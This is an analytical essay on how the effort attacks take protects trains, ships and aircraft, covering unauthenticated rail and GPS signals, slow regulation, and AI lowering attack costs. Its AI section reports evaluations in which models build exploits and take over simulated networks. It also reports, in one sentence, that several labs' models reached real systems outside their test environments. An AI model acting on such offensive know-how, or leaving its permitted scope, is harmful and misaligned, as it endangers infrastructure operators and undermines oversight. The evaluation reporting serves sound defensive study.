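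A well-documented example comes from American railways. A device at the rear of a freight train exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command, but the radio link lacks secure authentication. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025), somebody reported the weakness to the Association of American Railroads as early as 2005. The researcher Neil Smith found it again in 2012, and he and the government's industrial security team spent several years trying to persuade the association to fix it. By Smith's account, the association would not accept a laboratory demonstration and wanted real-world proof. That was hard to provide because it would have meant interfering with the brakes of a working train.

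A magazine published Smith's findings in 2016, and the association called the article inaccurate. Another researcher, Eric Reuter, presented the weakness at a conference in 2018. CISA issued an advisory in July 2025, after Smith had submitted the findings again. By then, the association planned to replace about 70,000 devices, starting in 2026. Much of this history comes from Smith, but the dates of the article, the conference and the advisory leave little doubt that the weakness was public for years before the replacement began.

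CISA has given two different accounts of how difficult the attack is. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) carries the warning "Low attack complexity". But CISA's Chris Butera told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, which "limits the feasibility of widespread exploitation". Smith disputes that an attacker must be close. Both descriptions can still be true, because stopping one train may be fairly easy while stopping hundreds across a continent takes many people. Butera's reassurance is about the second case and offers little comfort to the crew of a single train. CISA's judgement that attacks on TCAS are unlikely outside a laboratory also rests on the effort they take.

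The repair is slow because, as with ADS-B, the fault is in a shared standard that no manufacturer can correct alone. Siemens, whose rail division makes affected devices, told customers that it had no specific countermeasure for its own products. Butera also said that the fix requires changing an enforced standard. But this standard belongs to one industry in one region, and that industry's association coordinates it. Changing a worldwide aviation signal would involve far more parties.

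When a repair takes ten years, the relevant risk is the chance of an attack at any point in those ten years. As an invented example, a 1% chance each year adds up to about 10% over the decade. If better tools raise the annual chance to 5%, the total is about 40%. An owner who waits for the first attack before ordering a replacement stays exposed for another ten years after everyone has learned that the attack works. Nobody has reliable annual figures for trains or aircraft, but the longer a repair takes, the less a low risk today justifies delaying it.

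### What regulators have done

Congress told the FAA in 2018 to revise its regulations so that flight-control and guidance systems are secure against unauthorised access. The FAA published a proposal in August 2024 and took comments until October. The proposal covers large aircraft, engines and propellers, and is meant to standardise security requirements and make certification cheaper and faster, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards For Aircraft*. By June 2026, the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News, and GAO still described it as a proposal in July.

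The eight-year delay has probably reduced protection less than its length suggests, because the FAA has kept applying special conditions to individual designs and based the proposed rule largely on them. GAO found that the special conditions and the proposed rule, taken together, were consistent with every practice it looked for. But neither would authenticate the signals that aircraft receive from satellites, controllers and other aircraft. An aircraft design rule can require receivers to check signatures, but only the operators of GPS can add signatures to GPS signals.

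GAO's July report was more critical of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees security at airports and airlines. The TSA's cybersecurity plan dates from 2018 and does not identify the offices responsible for carrying it out. Of the 11 companies and organisations GAO interviewed, three found the TSA's role in aviation cybersecurity hard to understand. Another three said the TSA's emergency requirements of March 2023 had caused confusion, because they had assumed the FAA was in charge. The TSA later clarified that the requirements did not cover equipment that keeps an aircraft airworthy, and in 2024 Congress gave the FAA sole authority over the cybersecurity of civil aircraft. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the clarification and the new law suggest the confusion was real.

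GAO also found that the FAA had fully achieved three of the seven objectives under its goal of protecting its own networks, and that only one of seven responsible offices could show it had monitored its progress. The FAA's requested budget for cybersecurity research fell from $6.4 million in 2024 to $4.6 million in 2026, while the request for its air traffic organisation rose from $9.9 billion to $10.9 billion. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that an inspector general's audit in April 2026 had already found that the FAA was following outdated security baselines for its 45 most critical air traffic systems.

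A separate GAO audit, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), published in September, examined the radio signals themselves. It found that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or the possible countermeasures, and had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. A quarter of a century earlier, the Volpe Center had recommended systems to monitor and locate accidental interference wherever losing GPS would be intolerable. The FAA's parent department accepted that recommendation, but GAO was still asking for something similar in 2026.

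The same audit covers the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange. GAO warned that an attacker could, for example, send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance, and asked the FAA for a plan to strengthen authentication. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine recommendations from the September audit, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to the single recommendation made to the TSA in July. The Department of Transportation's response to the Volpe report shows that accepting a recommendation does not reliably predict what will happen.

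### The case for moving slowly

Regulators and manufacturers have a serious argument for moving cautiously. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) noted that nobody had reported a successful cyberattack on an airliner's systems, and GAO's July 2026 report makes a similar statement about avionics. Crews can fall back on inertial sensors, ground beacons and controllers. Few accidents involve spoofing, and the strongest candidates, such as the grounding of the *MSC Antonia*, still have no published official finding. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief who now works for a security company, warned against drawing firm conclusions about aircraft security from the July report, which mostly concerns planning, budgets and monitoring. ClearanceJobs' *Government watchdog warned more needs to be done with commercial airplane security* (2026) also quotes him calling the report's recommendations sound.

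Authentication can also create new faults. The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day. If a signature check wrongly rejected one flight in 10,000, controllers would see about four genuine aircraft a day flagged as false, or lose them from the display. Because real forgeries are very rare, controllers would soon learn to ignore the flag or would spend their time on false alarms. An expired key or a software error could also affect every aircraft of one type at once, whereas an attacker's transmitter affects only those within range. Because crews use the system to keep their aircraft apart, a careful engineer would want years of trials before letting the check remove anything from the screen.

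That argument justifies long trials, but it doesn't explain why so few had started. Galileo's public test phase took less than four years, and it put nobody at risk because existing receivers could ignore the new codes. Aviation could similarly run a check in the background, recording what the check would have rejected without acting on it.

The safety record is good evidence about the past, when most of the interference that reached airliners was probably aimed at drones and missiles. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if someone targeted an airliner. The claim that there have been "no reported attacks" depends on somebody being able to notice one, and the FAA has no continuous monitoring of its own. That claim also excludes GPS spoofing, which feeds false data to avionics every day. The layers of protection are real, but regulators have to keep paying for them, and some of the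 authorities that rely on them are retiring radars to save money.

### Ground-based backups and eLoran

The alternative to repairing a satellite signal is a second source of position and time that does not depend on it. Loran, an older system, used a chain of powerful transmitters on the ground. A receiver worked out its position from the small differences between the arrival times of their pulses. eLoran is a modernised version with better timing and corrections. Its signals are far stronger on arrival than satellite signals, so drowning them out takes much more power. This protection still depends on attacker effort, because a signal's strength does not prove who sent it as a digital signature would, but an attacker would have to deceive two very different systems at the same time.

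The Volpe Center recommended in 2001 that the government continue modernising Loran. Supporters included Langhorne Bond, a former head of the FAA, who argued that any backup should let air traffic continue at the same capacity, because "it's not enough just to get the airplanes on the ground". Doubters included Kelly Markin, who managed navigation work at the FAA's consultant Mitre, and Bob Jackson, of the defence company Raytheon. Markin said that Loran could be made to work for some approaches but that the cost of equipping aircraft was a problem. Jackson said that Loran transmitters can interfere with one another. Raytheon had an interest in the outcome because it was developing a satellite-based system for the FAA.

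Jim Carroll, who co-wrote the report, told Aviation Today that Loran's revival would be short-lived if no part of the transport industry adopted it. The US Coast Guard stopped its Loran-C broadcasts in 2010. In 2018 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a ground-based backup for GPS timing, but only if money became available.

Funding for a GPS backup has come and gone partly because nobody wants to commit first. Shipowners and airlines won't buy receivers for a signal that the government may switch off, and a government looking for savings sees transmitters with hardly any users. A backup would also help power grids and telephone networks, which use GPS for time, but the Coast Guard had to pay to run Loran. While GPS works, a backup looks like waste in every annual budget, because it is useful only in a failure that may not come for decades.

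Interest in a GPS backup has returned as interference has spread. On 4 June 2026, a House subcommittee heard five witnesses from the satellite, broadcasting, ground-based navigation and public-interest sectors, according to Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026). The variety of witnesses hints at another obstacle, since several technologies now compete to be the backup and choosing one means others lose out. RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) reports a proposal to establish eLoran in Canada and three European Space Agency research projects. RNTF's *An Expeditious Solution To GPS Interference* (2026) promotes an Aviation Week opinion article that calls for bringing eLoran back to aviation, and RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) argues that the US Defense Department needs a domestic backup and already has the mission to provide one. These are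 proposals from advocates and researchers, not government commitments to pay for transmitters.

Aircraft crews depend on the older ground beacons. The FAA had planned to start closing many of them in 2008, but postponed the closures by some years after the Volpe report. The beacons are useful today largely because aircraft already carry receivers for them. A new eLoran network would not help an airliner until its owner had bought, certified and installed additional equipment.

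## How much does AI reduce the effort an attack takes?

Repairs that take ten or twenty years leave plenty of time for attacks to get easier, and AI has already made some attacks on computers much easier. The evidence is strongest for company networks and industrial equipment, where AI developers and government laboratories have measured what models can do and security agencies have watched attackers use them. Of the six components of attacker effort, AI has clearly reduced knowledge, skill and working time. It has done much less to reduce the need for equipment and physical presence or the risk of discovery, which matters for any attack that needs a transmitter near its target.

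### Old flaws in industrial controllers

In August 2026 five US government agencies warned that attackers were preparing to interfere with Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The attackers searched for controllers that owners had left reachable from the internet, and they used AI to write programs for breaking into them. They were most interested in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026).

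The weaknesses were old. They included published flaws, outdated software and poorly configured passwords, and the information the attackers needed about the equipment was already public before AI arrived. Turning a published description into a program that works on a particular model of controller was harder and used to take a specialist. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" and that it helps attackers try other routes quickly and adapt when a defender blocks one.

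Attackers no longer need to be on site because owners connected the controllers to the internet, or let a contractor do it, and not because of AI. The agencies suspect that some owners don't know their equipment is exposed. Following the advice to disconnect the controllers would make attackers come to the site again, however good their programs become.

According to the agencies, the attackers were probably doing reconnaissance. They tested their techniques on particular models and read data from controllers to learn how each site worked, so that they could disrupt it later. The agencies warned of possible equipment damage and tampering with emergency shutdown systems, but reported no damage so far. An attacker who can read a controller's data still has to understand the plant well enough to work out which change would cause harm, and the reconnaissance may have been an attempt to gain that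 understanding.

"Dramatically" is the agencies' judgement. They did not publish a comparison with how long such work took before, name the attackers, or explain how they knew that AI had written the programs. They do see evidence that they cannot publish, and five agencies with different duties signed the advisory. The advisory is good evidence that attackers use AI in this way, but tests are needed to measure how much effort AI saves.

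### Skill

For *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how well AI models can build exploits. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make software do what the attacker wants. In the two larger tests, the researchers told the models about flaws that developers had already repaired and asked for a working attack. Because the models were told about the flaws, the results mostly measure their skill at exploiting them.

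The first test used 41 flaws in a component that runs the code of web pages in Chrome and many other programs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took full control of the component in 21 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did so twice with extra software from its developer. For one flaw, Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time, while the exploits people had published worked only some of the time. One of the academics who built the test had once discussed the plan behind the model's exploit with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complicated.

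The second test used 898 flaws in widely used software, with a two-hour limit and some of the software's defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, or about 17%, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15, or under 2%. A third, much smaller test used programs that hold cryptocurrency, and the models had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. Mythos Preview broke all 12 programs and took about $35 million in simulated money, compared with roughly $20 million for the next best model.

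Cheng and colleagues concluded that building exploits would soon need "dramatically less specialist expertise". In May 2026 they expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. Anthropic sells its models, so worrying results can also help it advertise them, but outside academics built the first test and checked Anthropic's results, and other laboratories' models have since done well in government tests.

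These flaws already had patches, but that helps the owner of a controller, a ship or an older aircraft much less than it helps someone whose software updates itself overnight. A patch for such equipment may exist for years before anyone installs it. Until then, the published flaw remains open, and the patch may even show an attacker where to look.

### Working time and cost

The best measurements of working time come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that has tested AI models on hacking tasks since 2023. AISI builds simulated networks and instructs models to take them over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a simulated network of a small company with weak defences. Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was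 the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

AISI also gave the models separate puzzles, each testing one skill. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

Progress after April was fast, as the table shows. The results for the later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Yellow is a minor outlet, but its account is consistent with Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which also reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

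| Simulated target | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small company, weak defences (32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
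| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The industrial result shows that a model's failure can be weak evidence of its limits. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI said at the time that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, and a later version of the same model got through.

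The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a network that AISI spent five months building with the American security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) explains that this one had stronger controls and no planted route. Both OpenAI models broke into the network on every run they completed, without human help.

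*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, so the new release cut both time and cost by about 60%. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, $168 would buy less than two hours of a specialist's work.

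In an AISI comparison, GPT-5.5 took a little over 10 minutes on a task that might take a human expert about 12 hours, Digital Today reported. That is roughly 70 times less, but one striking task doesn't give a general rate. A broader measure is the length of task, in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its November 2025 estimate was every 8 months. The newer rate would make tasks almost six times longer after a year, compared with almost three times at the earlier rate.

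### The conditions of the tests

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that developers use to stop them from helping with cyberattacks, and stressed that its results do not reflect what the public can do with the same models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further conditions of the test. Automatic protection software ran on the computers, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

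The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these. A competent security team has time to notice something during a 15-hour run, and an attacker they remove has to start again. In AISI's April tests, a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm, so it could try things that would have been reckless in a real network. The mistaken starting position also weakens the claim that the models broke in from outside, although they still had to get through the protected services it let them reach.

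Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The simulated company had no real users to trick and none of the forgotten machines and old accounts that build up in most organisations. The models also worked alone, whereas most real attackers would steer them at least a little. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but it expects that human steering or a larger budget could improve the results.

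AI models still fail against some targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had OpenAI's models attack real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on "hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and on "easy" ones from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so a challenge's difficulty for people may not match its difficulty for models.

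Safeguards limit what an attacker can do with a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but they do little for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Schneier argued in July, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, that small, freely available models were already as good as the best commercial ones, and that having commercial models report malicious users to the authorities would delay attackers by a few months at best. In AISI's 2025 tests, however, open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. AISI found in 2026 that the gap had narrowed, but warned that this does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability. Schneier therefore overstated how good the free models were, but a lag of some months supports much the same conclusion about safeguards.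 They delay an attacker's access to a given level of ability by months, which hardly matters for equipment that takes ten years to replace.

### Equipment, presence and the risk of discovery

An attack on a computer network takes little equipment beyond a computer and access to a model. The NCSC found that attackers in late 2026 were using cheap open-weight models or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. Reselling also hides the customer from the model's developer, who sees only the reseller's account.

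In every test, AISI gave the model a connection to the target network and measured what it did from there. The tests therefore did not cover attacks that require someone to get physically near the target first.

AI can make attackers easier or harder to catch. The NCSC found that attacks by AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps itself, were noisy and so easy to detect, but cautioned that this could change if people build quieter agents. The attackers in the American advisory had already disguised their programs as ordinary monitoring software. AI may also weaken deterrence. A person who spends two years learning to break into industrial equipment leaves traces with teachers and colleagues and on forums, while someone who asks a model running at home may leave none. However, nobody seems to have measured how often such traces have led to an arrest.

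### When neglected targets start to pay

Cheaper attacks matter most for targets that nobody bothered to attack before. In a 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues use a calculation of a criminal's gain to explain why small programs escape attention, and argue that AI will end that neglect. Their formula can be written G = g × n − C, where G is the gain, g the profit per victim, n the number of victims and C the cost of the attack. An attack therefore needs at least C ÷ g victims to be worthwhile.

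In an example with invented numbers, an attack on one product would reach 500,000 customers, an attack on another would reach 2,000, and a criminal can make $20 from each customer. The smaller product costs a tenth as much to attack, because fewer people have looked for its flaws, but it has 1/250 as many customers. AI then cuts the cost of both attacks by 90%.

| | Popular product | Neglected product |
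|---|---|---|
| Profit from all victims | $10,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost without AI | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain without AI | $9,000,000 | −$60,000 |
| Cost with AI | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Gain with AI | $9,900,000 | $30,000 |

AI raises the gain from attacking the popular product by a tenth, and criminals were already attacking it. Attacking the neglected product used to lose money and is now profitable. Its customers had been safe because a criminal needed 5,000 victims to cover the cost, and now 500 are enough. The product itself has not changed, and its owner may not know that it has become a target. If the market has a hundred products with between 500 and 5,000 customers, they all become worth attacking at about the same time.

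The result depends on how much of the cost AI can remove. Suppose that AI cuts the cost of research and programming by 90% but doesn't reduce the rest of the $100,000, which goes on things like equipment, travel or moving the stolen money. If those other costs make up more than about a third of the total, the attack on the neglected product still loses money. Costs that arise separately for each victim are a bigger obstacle. If the criminal had to visit every customer and each visit cost $25, the attack would lose $5 per victim, however many victims there were.

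AI can also raise g, the profit from each victim. Criminals usually treat all their victims alike, because studying each one takes too long. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could study victims individually, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The search cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, but they noted that one small model of the time already beat the original GPT-4 on accuracy at a hundredth of the price.

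They pointed out that errors matter less to a criminal than to most users of AI. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the criminal loses about 10% of the takings. An airline could not accept software that failed that often. This helps explain why attackers can adopt unreliable tools sooner than defenders of safety-critical equipment can.

The paper assumed in May 2025 that models were not yet as good as human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, so well-resourced attackers would gain little from them. Tests in 2026 have made that assumption out of date, and a model that carries out an attack plan two experts had dismissed could be useful to a government's hackers as well. The paper's formula, like Florêncio and Herley's, covers only attackers who want money. A lower C also puts an attack meant to cause harm within reach of a smaller budget, but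 the formula cannot predict whether anyone will try.

### New ability, or only more attacks?

One serious objection is that AI lets attackers do more of what they already did but gives them no new abilities. On this view, anyone who could withstand the attackers of 2024 can withstand those of 2026 if they keep up basic precautions.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers had taken programs meant for testing a company's own security and used them against others. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), an article in the security news service The Record, the NCSC found the agents faster, cheaper and more persistent than human attackers working without them. The agents searched exhaustively and learned immediately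 from failures. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had earlier described the danger as coming from AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", which also suggests that skill still mattered. Schneier agreed in July that all the models did better with a skilled attacker in charge, but thought they needed less and less direction.

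Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whose ability is in question. If a tool raises the number of people who can carry out an attack from a thousand to a million, 999,000 people gain a new ability, even though the attack itself is not new. If one person in a hundred would misuse that ability, the number of likely attackers rises from 10 to 10,000. If Schneier is right that long training also teaches restraint, a larger share of the newcomers will be willing to do harm, and the number will rise further. In one post, the NCSC describes the weaknesses as old and says that the new programs all contributed to "an uplift in capability". Both statements are consistent with existing attacks becoming available to more people.

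Scale alone is enough to defeat protection that rests on attacker effort. A sound cryptographic signature stops the millionth attempt as well as the first, so extra attempts do little harm. But a forgotten password that is safe only because nobody has time to look for it stops being safe once attackers can search everywhere. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years and that an agent can now find in minutes. At the launch of the agency's annual review, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the threat was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because people had tolerated weaknesses for too long (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

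In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their test environments during security evaluations, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Most of them got in by basic means, such as passwords or keys that someone had left exposed.

The objection is weaker when applied to the strongest AI models. The attacks that the NCSC described in November used existing tools and cheap open-weight models, which lag some months behind the strongest ones. In Zero Energy, the models devised experiments, combined what they learned from several systems and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. Together with the exploit that two experts had thought too complicated, this is evidence of ability that few human attackers have, although only under laboratory conditions.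 A week after its November finding, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which tells all organisations that their risk calculations have changed.

The timing of the rise also calls for some caution. On 22 September, The Record reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported its marked rise. These statements can all be true, because the autumn attacks used old weaknesses, not the thousands of newly found ones. But reports of the November finding give no count of incidents, and some of the increase may have come from victims and investigators learning to look for signs of AI. By then, the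 FBI had also warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most common of the programs.

In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, through weaknesses that owners have neglected. The agency wants organisations to spend more on security, though the American advisory describes attackers who already seem to be preparing for something similar. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the same annual review, the NCSC judged it unlikely that AI would fundamentally change attackers' goals and highly likely that it would increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Reducing the effort an attack takes is therefore most dangerous where someone already had a reason to attack and was held back only by the work involved.

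## Will cheaper attacks mean more attacks on aircraft and ships?

Attacks on satellite navigation became cheaper and easier long before AI could help with them, so the past twenty years offer some evidence of what happens when attacks take less effort. GPS spoofing was once a subject for specialists. The earliest work on it that Felux and colleagues cite is a 1992 master's thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology. From the early 2000s, the cost fell as companies sold equipment that could spoof GPS and programmers gave away software for it.

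In June 2013, Todd Humphreys, an engineering professor at the University of Texas at Austin, and a team of graduate students took an $80 million, 213-foot yacht off course in the Mediterranean by sending false signals to its GPS receivers. They built their device for less than $3,000, according to CBS News' *UT Researchers Use GPS 'Spoofing' To Divert $80M Yacht*. They wanted to measure how difficult such an attack would be at sea, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Humphreys Research Group Successfully Spoofs an $80 million Yacht at Sea* (2013). Humphreys told NBC News that the idea of spoofing had been known for perhaps twenty years, and that people had "come to trust their electronic chart displays".

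The $3,000 covers only the equipment, not the years of training of the professional GPS researchers who built the device. By 2013, then, spoofing a ship still required expertise, but money was largely no longer an obstacle.

Spoofing of airliners did not become common for another ten years. If price had been the main obstacle, spoofing should have spread gradually as the price fell, but it began on a large scale around war zones. Earlier episodes may have escaped notice because few people were looking. The OpenSky Network, the volunteer project whose recordings of aircraft broadcasts Felux and colleagues used, started with eight receivers and now has more than 7,000. But a long, steady rise in civilian spoofing would probably have left more traces than anyone has reported.

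### Who interferes with satellite navigation

Most flights that lose satellite navigation lose it because of interference by armed forces. The shapes of the false tracks, which would suit drones and missiles, suggest this, as does the timing. Spoofing affected between 1,000 and 1,500 flights a day worldwide from about May 2024, but fewer than 500 from about September, although it had not become any harder to do. Felux and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the Middle East and the Black Sea, which both have heavy air traffic. In the Middle East, a spoofer that had run almost all day, every day, during the summer began to operate only occasionally.

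Other changes followed military events. In early August 2024, Ukrainian forces destroyed an oil platform in the Black Sea that, according to a Ukrainian spokesperson, housed a spoofer. The false positions in the area changed afterwards, although spoofers elsewhere kept working. On the Korean border, jamming began on 28 May 2024, the day North Korea started sending balloons filled with rubbish to the South. Spoofing followed two days later and affected even aircraft on the ground at Incheon, South Korea's main international airport. A few operators evidently account for a large share of the affected flights, and the totals rise and fall with their decisions.

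Governments also cause interference in peacetime. Felux and colleagues detected spoofing around Hong Kong and Macau on 18 December 2024, when President Xi Jinping arrived in Macau for an anniversary. They found it on only two other days that month, which suggests, but does not prove, that it was a security measure. The false collision alarms near Washington in March 2025 may be another example. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Senator Ted Cruz, the Navy and the Secret Service had tested anti-drone equipment despite a warning from the FAA. The Secret Service denies involvement.

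Armed forces can already jam and spoof without AI, so effort was never the obstacle for them. They have transmitters, places to put them and trained staff, and their own governments protect them from prosecution. AI may save them some labour.

It is less clear whether armed forces disturb civil flights only by accident. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Humphreys argues that much Russian interference belongs to the war in Ukraine, but that interference from Kaliningrad or the Estonian border, far from the front, is more likely offensive. Humphreys adds that some of the techniques seem "specially designed to disrupt Western aviation". In 2024, interference that Estonia traced to Russia made the satellite-based approaches at Tartu airport unusable, and commercial flights stopped for weeks until the airport had an approach that used ground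 beacons. But a transmitter in Kaliningrad could also be meant to protect the territory from drones, and the laboratory's short account gives no measurements that would distinguish the two purposes. If Humphreys is right, political caution is what limits these attacks, and cheaper tools will have little effect on that caution.

Counting affected flights also overstates the armed forces' share of interference. One powerful transmitter near a busy route can disturb hundreds of flights a day, while a small one beside a road disturbs a single piece of airport equipment for a few minutes. A count of the people who interfere would include many more civilians.

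### Where almost no effort is enough

In August 2012, a driver in New Jersey used a jammer to stop his employer from tracking his company pickup truck. AVweb's *GPS Jammer Fined $32,000* describes the device as inexpensive and easy to buy on the internet. When he was near Newark airport, the jammer interfered with a satellite-based landing aid that engineers were testing. He did not need to know anything about aviation or how a jammer works.

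The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces American radio law, found the truck a day after the FAA complained, according to Inside GNSS's *FCC Fines Operator of GPS Jammer That Affected Newark Airport GBAS*. The FCC could have fined the driver up to $112,500, and proposed $31,875. CommLawBlog (2016) reports that the FCC settled for $2,360 in four instalments, with the rest payable only if he broke the rules again within three years. He also lost his job, which probably cost him more than the settlement.

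He was one of many. Airport engineers changed the software and moved antennas, but they still recorded about five jamming events a day, mostly on weekdays, from vehicles on the nearby turnpike. That is roughly 1,300 a year at one airport, though the same commuters may account for many of them. Only a couple of events had a significant effect on the landing aid. In 2018 the FAA complained again, and agents traced the signal to another van. *NJ Resident to Pay FCC $5,000 to Settle GPS Interference Case* (Inside Towers, 2019) reports the settlement. None of these drivers seems to have wanted to harm aircraft, and fear of punishment doesn't deter people who don't know they are interfering with an airport.

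Over a weekend in late August 2023, unauthorised people deliberately stopped trains in several parts of Poland by sending the radio signal that railway staff use to stop nearby trains in an emergency. The signal requires no authentication. Some railway radios also played the Russian anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin. Notes from Poland (2023) reports that police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a police officer, on the Sunday, within hours of their stopping trains. Prosecutors charged both with offences that carry up to eight years in prison.

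Two days after the arrests, unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four other regions, according to Reuters. Publicity may have encouraged imitators, or police may not have found everyone involved in the earlier incidents.

Polish officials and security specialists disagreed about the motive. A deputy interior minister saw an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. The security website Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks rather than cyberattacks, since nobody had to break into anything. It wrote that anyone could have learned to send the signal and that similar incidents had happened before. It was surprised that "only now" had someone thought of using the signal for pranks at a time of such tension with Russia and Belarus. Each explanation may be correct for some of the people involved that weekend. Whatever the motive, sending the signal took as little effort before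 August 2023 as it did that month, but now several people wanted to do it at once.

In a later case that lasted much longer, Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) and the police arrested a 57-year-old man in Wrocław in April 2025 as he was trying to stop another train. ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* dates the first incidents to March 2024 and says that he stopped trains on the city's bridges, risking a major disaster. The railway operator had said in 2023 that unauthorised stops posed no danger to passengers. A stationary train is usually safe, which is why the signal exists. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the Polish cases are a better guide to how many people will misuse an open radio signal than to how much harm they would do in aviation.

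Attacking air traffic voice radio takes about as little effort. Between 30 September and 3 November 2016, one person near Melbourne impersonated controllers and aircraft in distress. *Unlawful communications, Melbourne area, Victoria, September to November 2016*, the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes a Boeing 737 that was about 200 feet above the ground when its crew heard an order to break off the landing. They obeyed because questioning the order at that height might have caused more confusion. The real controller told them at once that the order was false, but they had already begun to climb. They landed safely on the next attempt. False distress calls also drew in the national rescue authority. The ATSB judged the overall effect minimal and called such broadcasts rare. Police charged the man with five offences.

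Trains and voice radio show roughly what happens when an attack takes almost no knowledge, skill or time, and the only remaining obstacles are getting a transmitter, being near the target and risking arrest. Most people who could attack never do, but some do, usually alone or in groups of two or three, and sometimes in bursts that follow the news.

### Six components of effort in a radio attack

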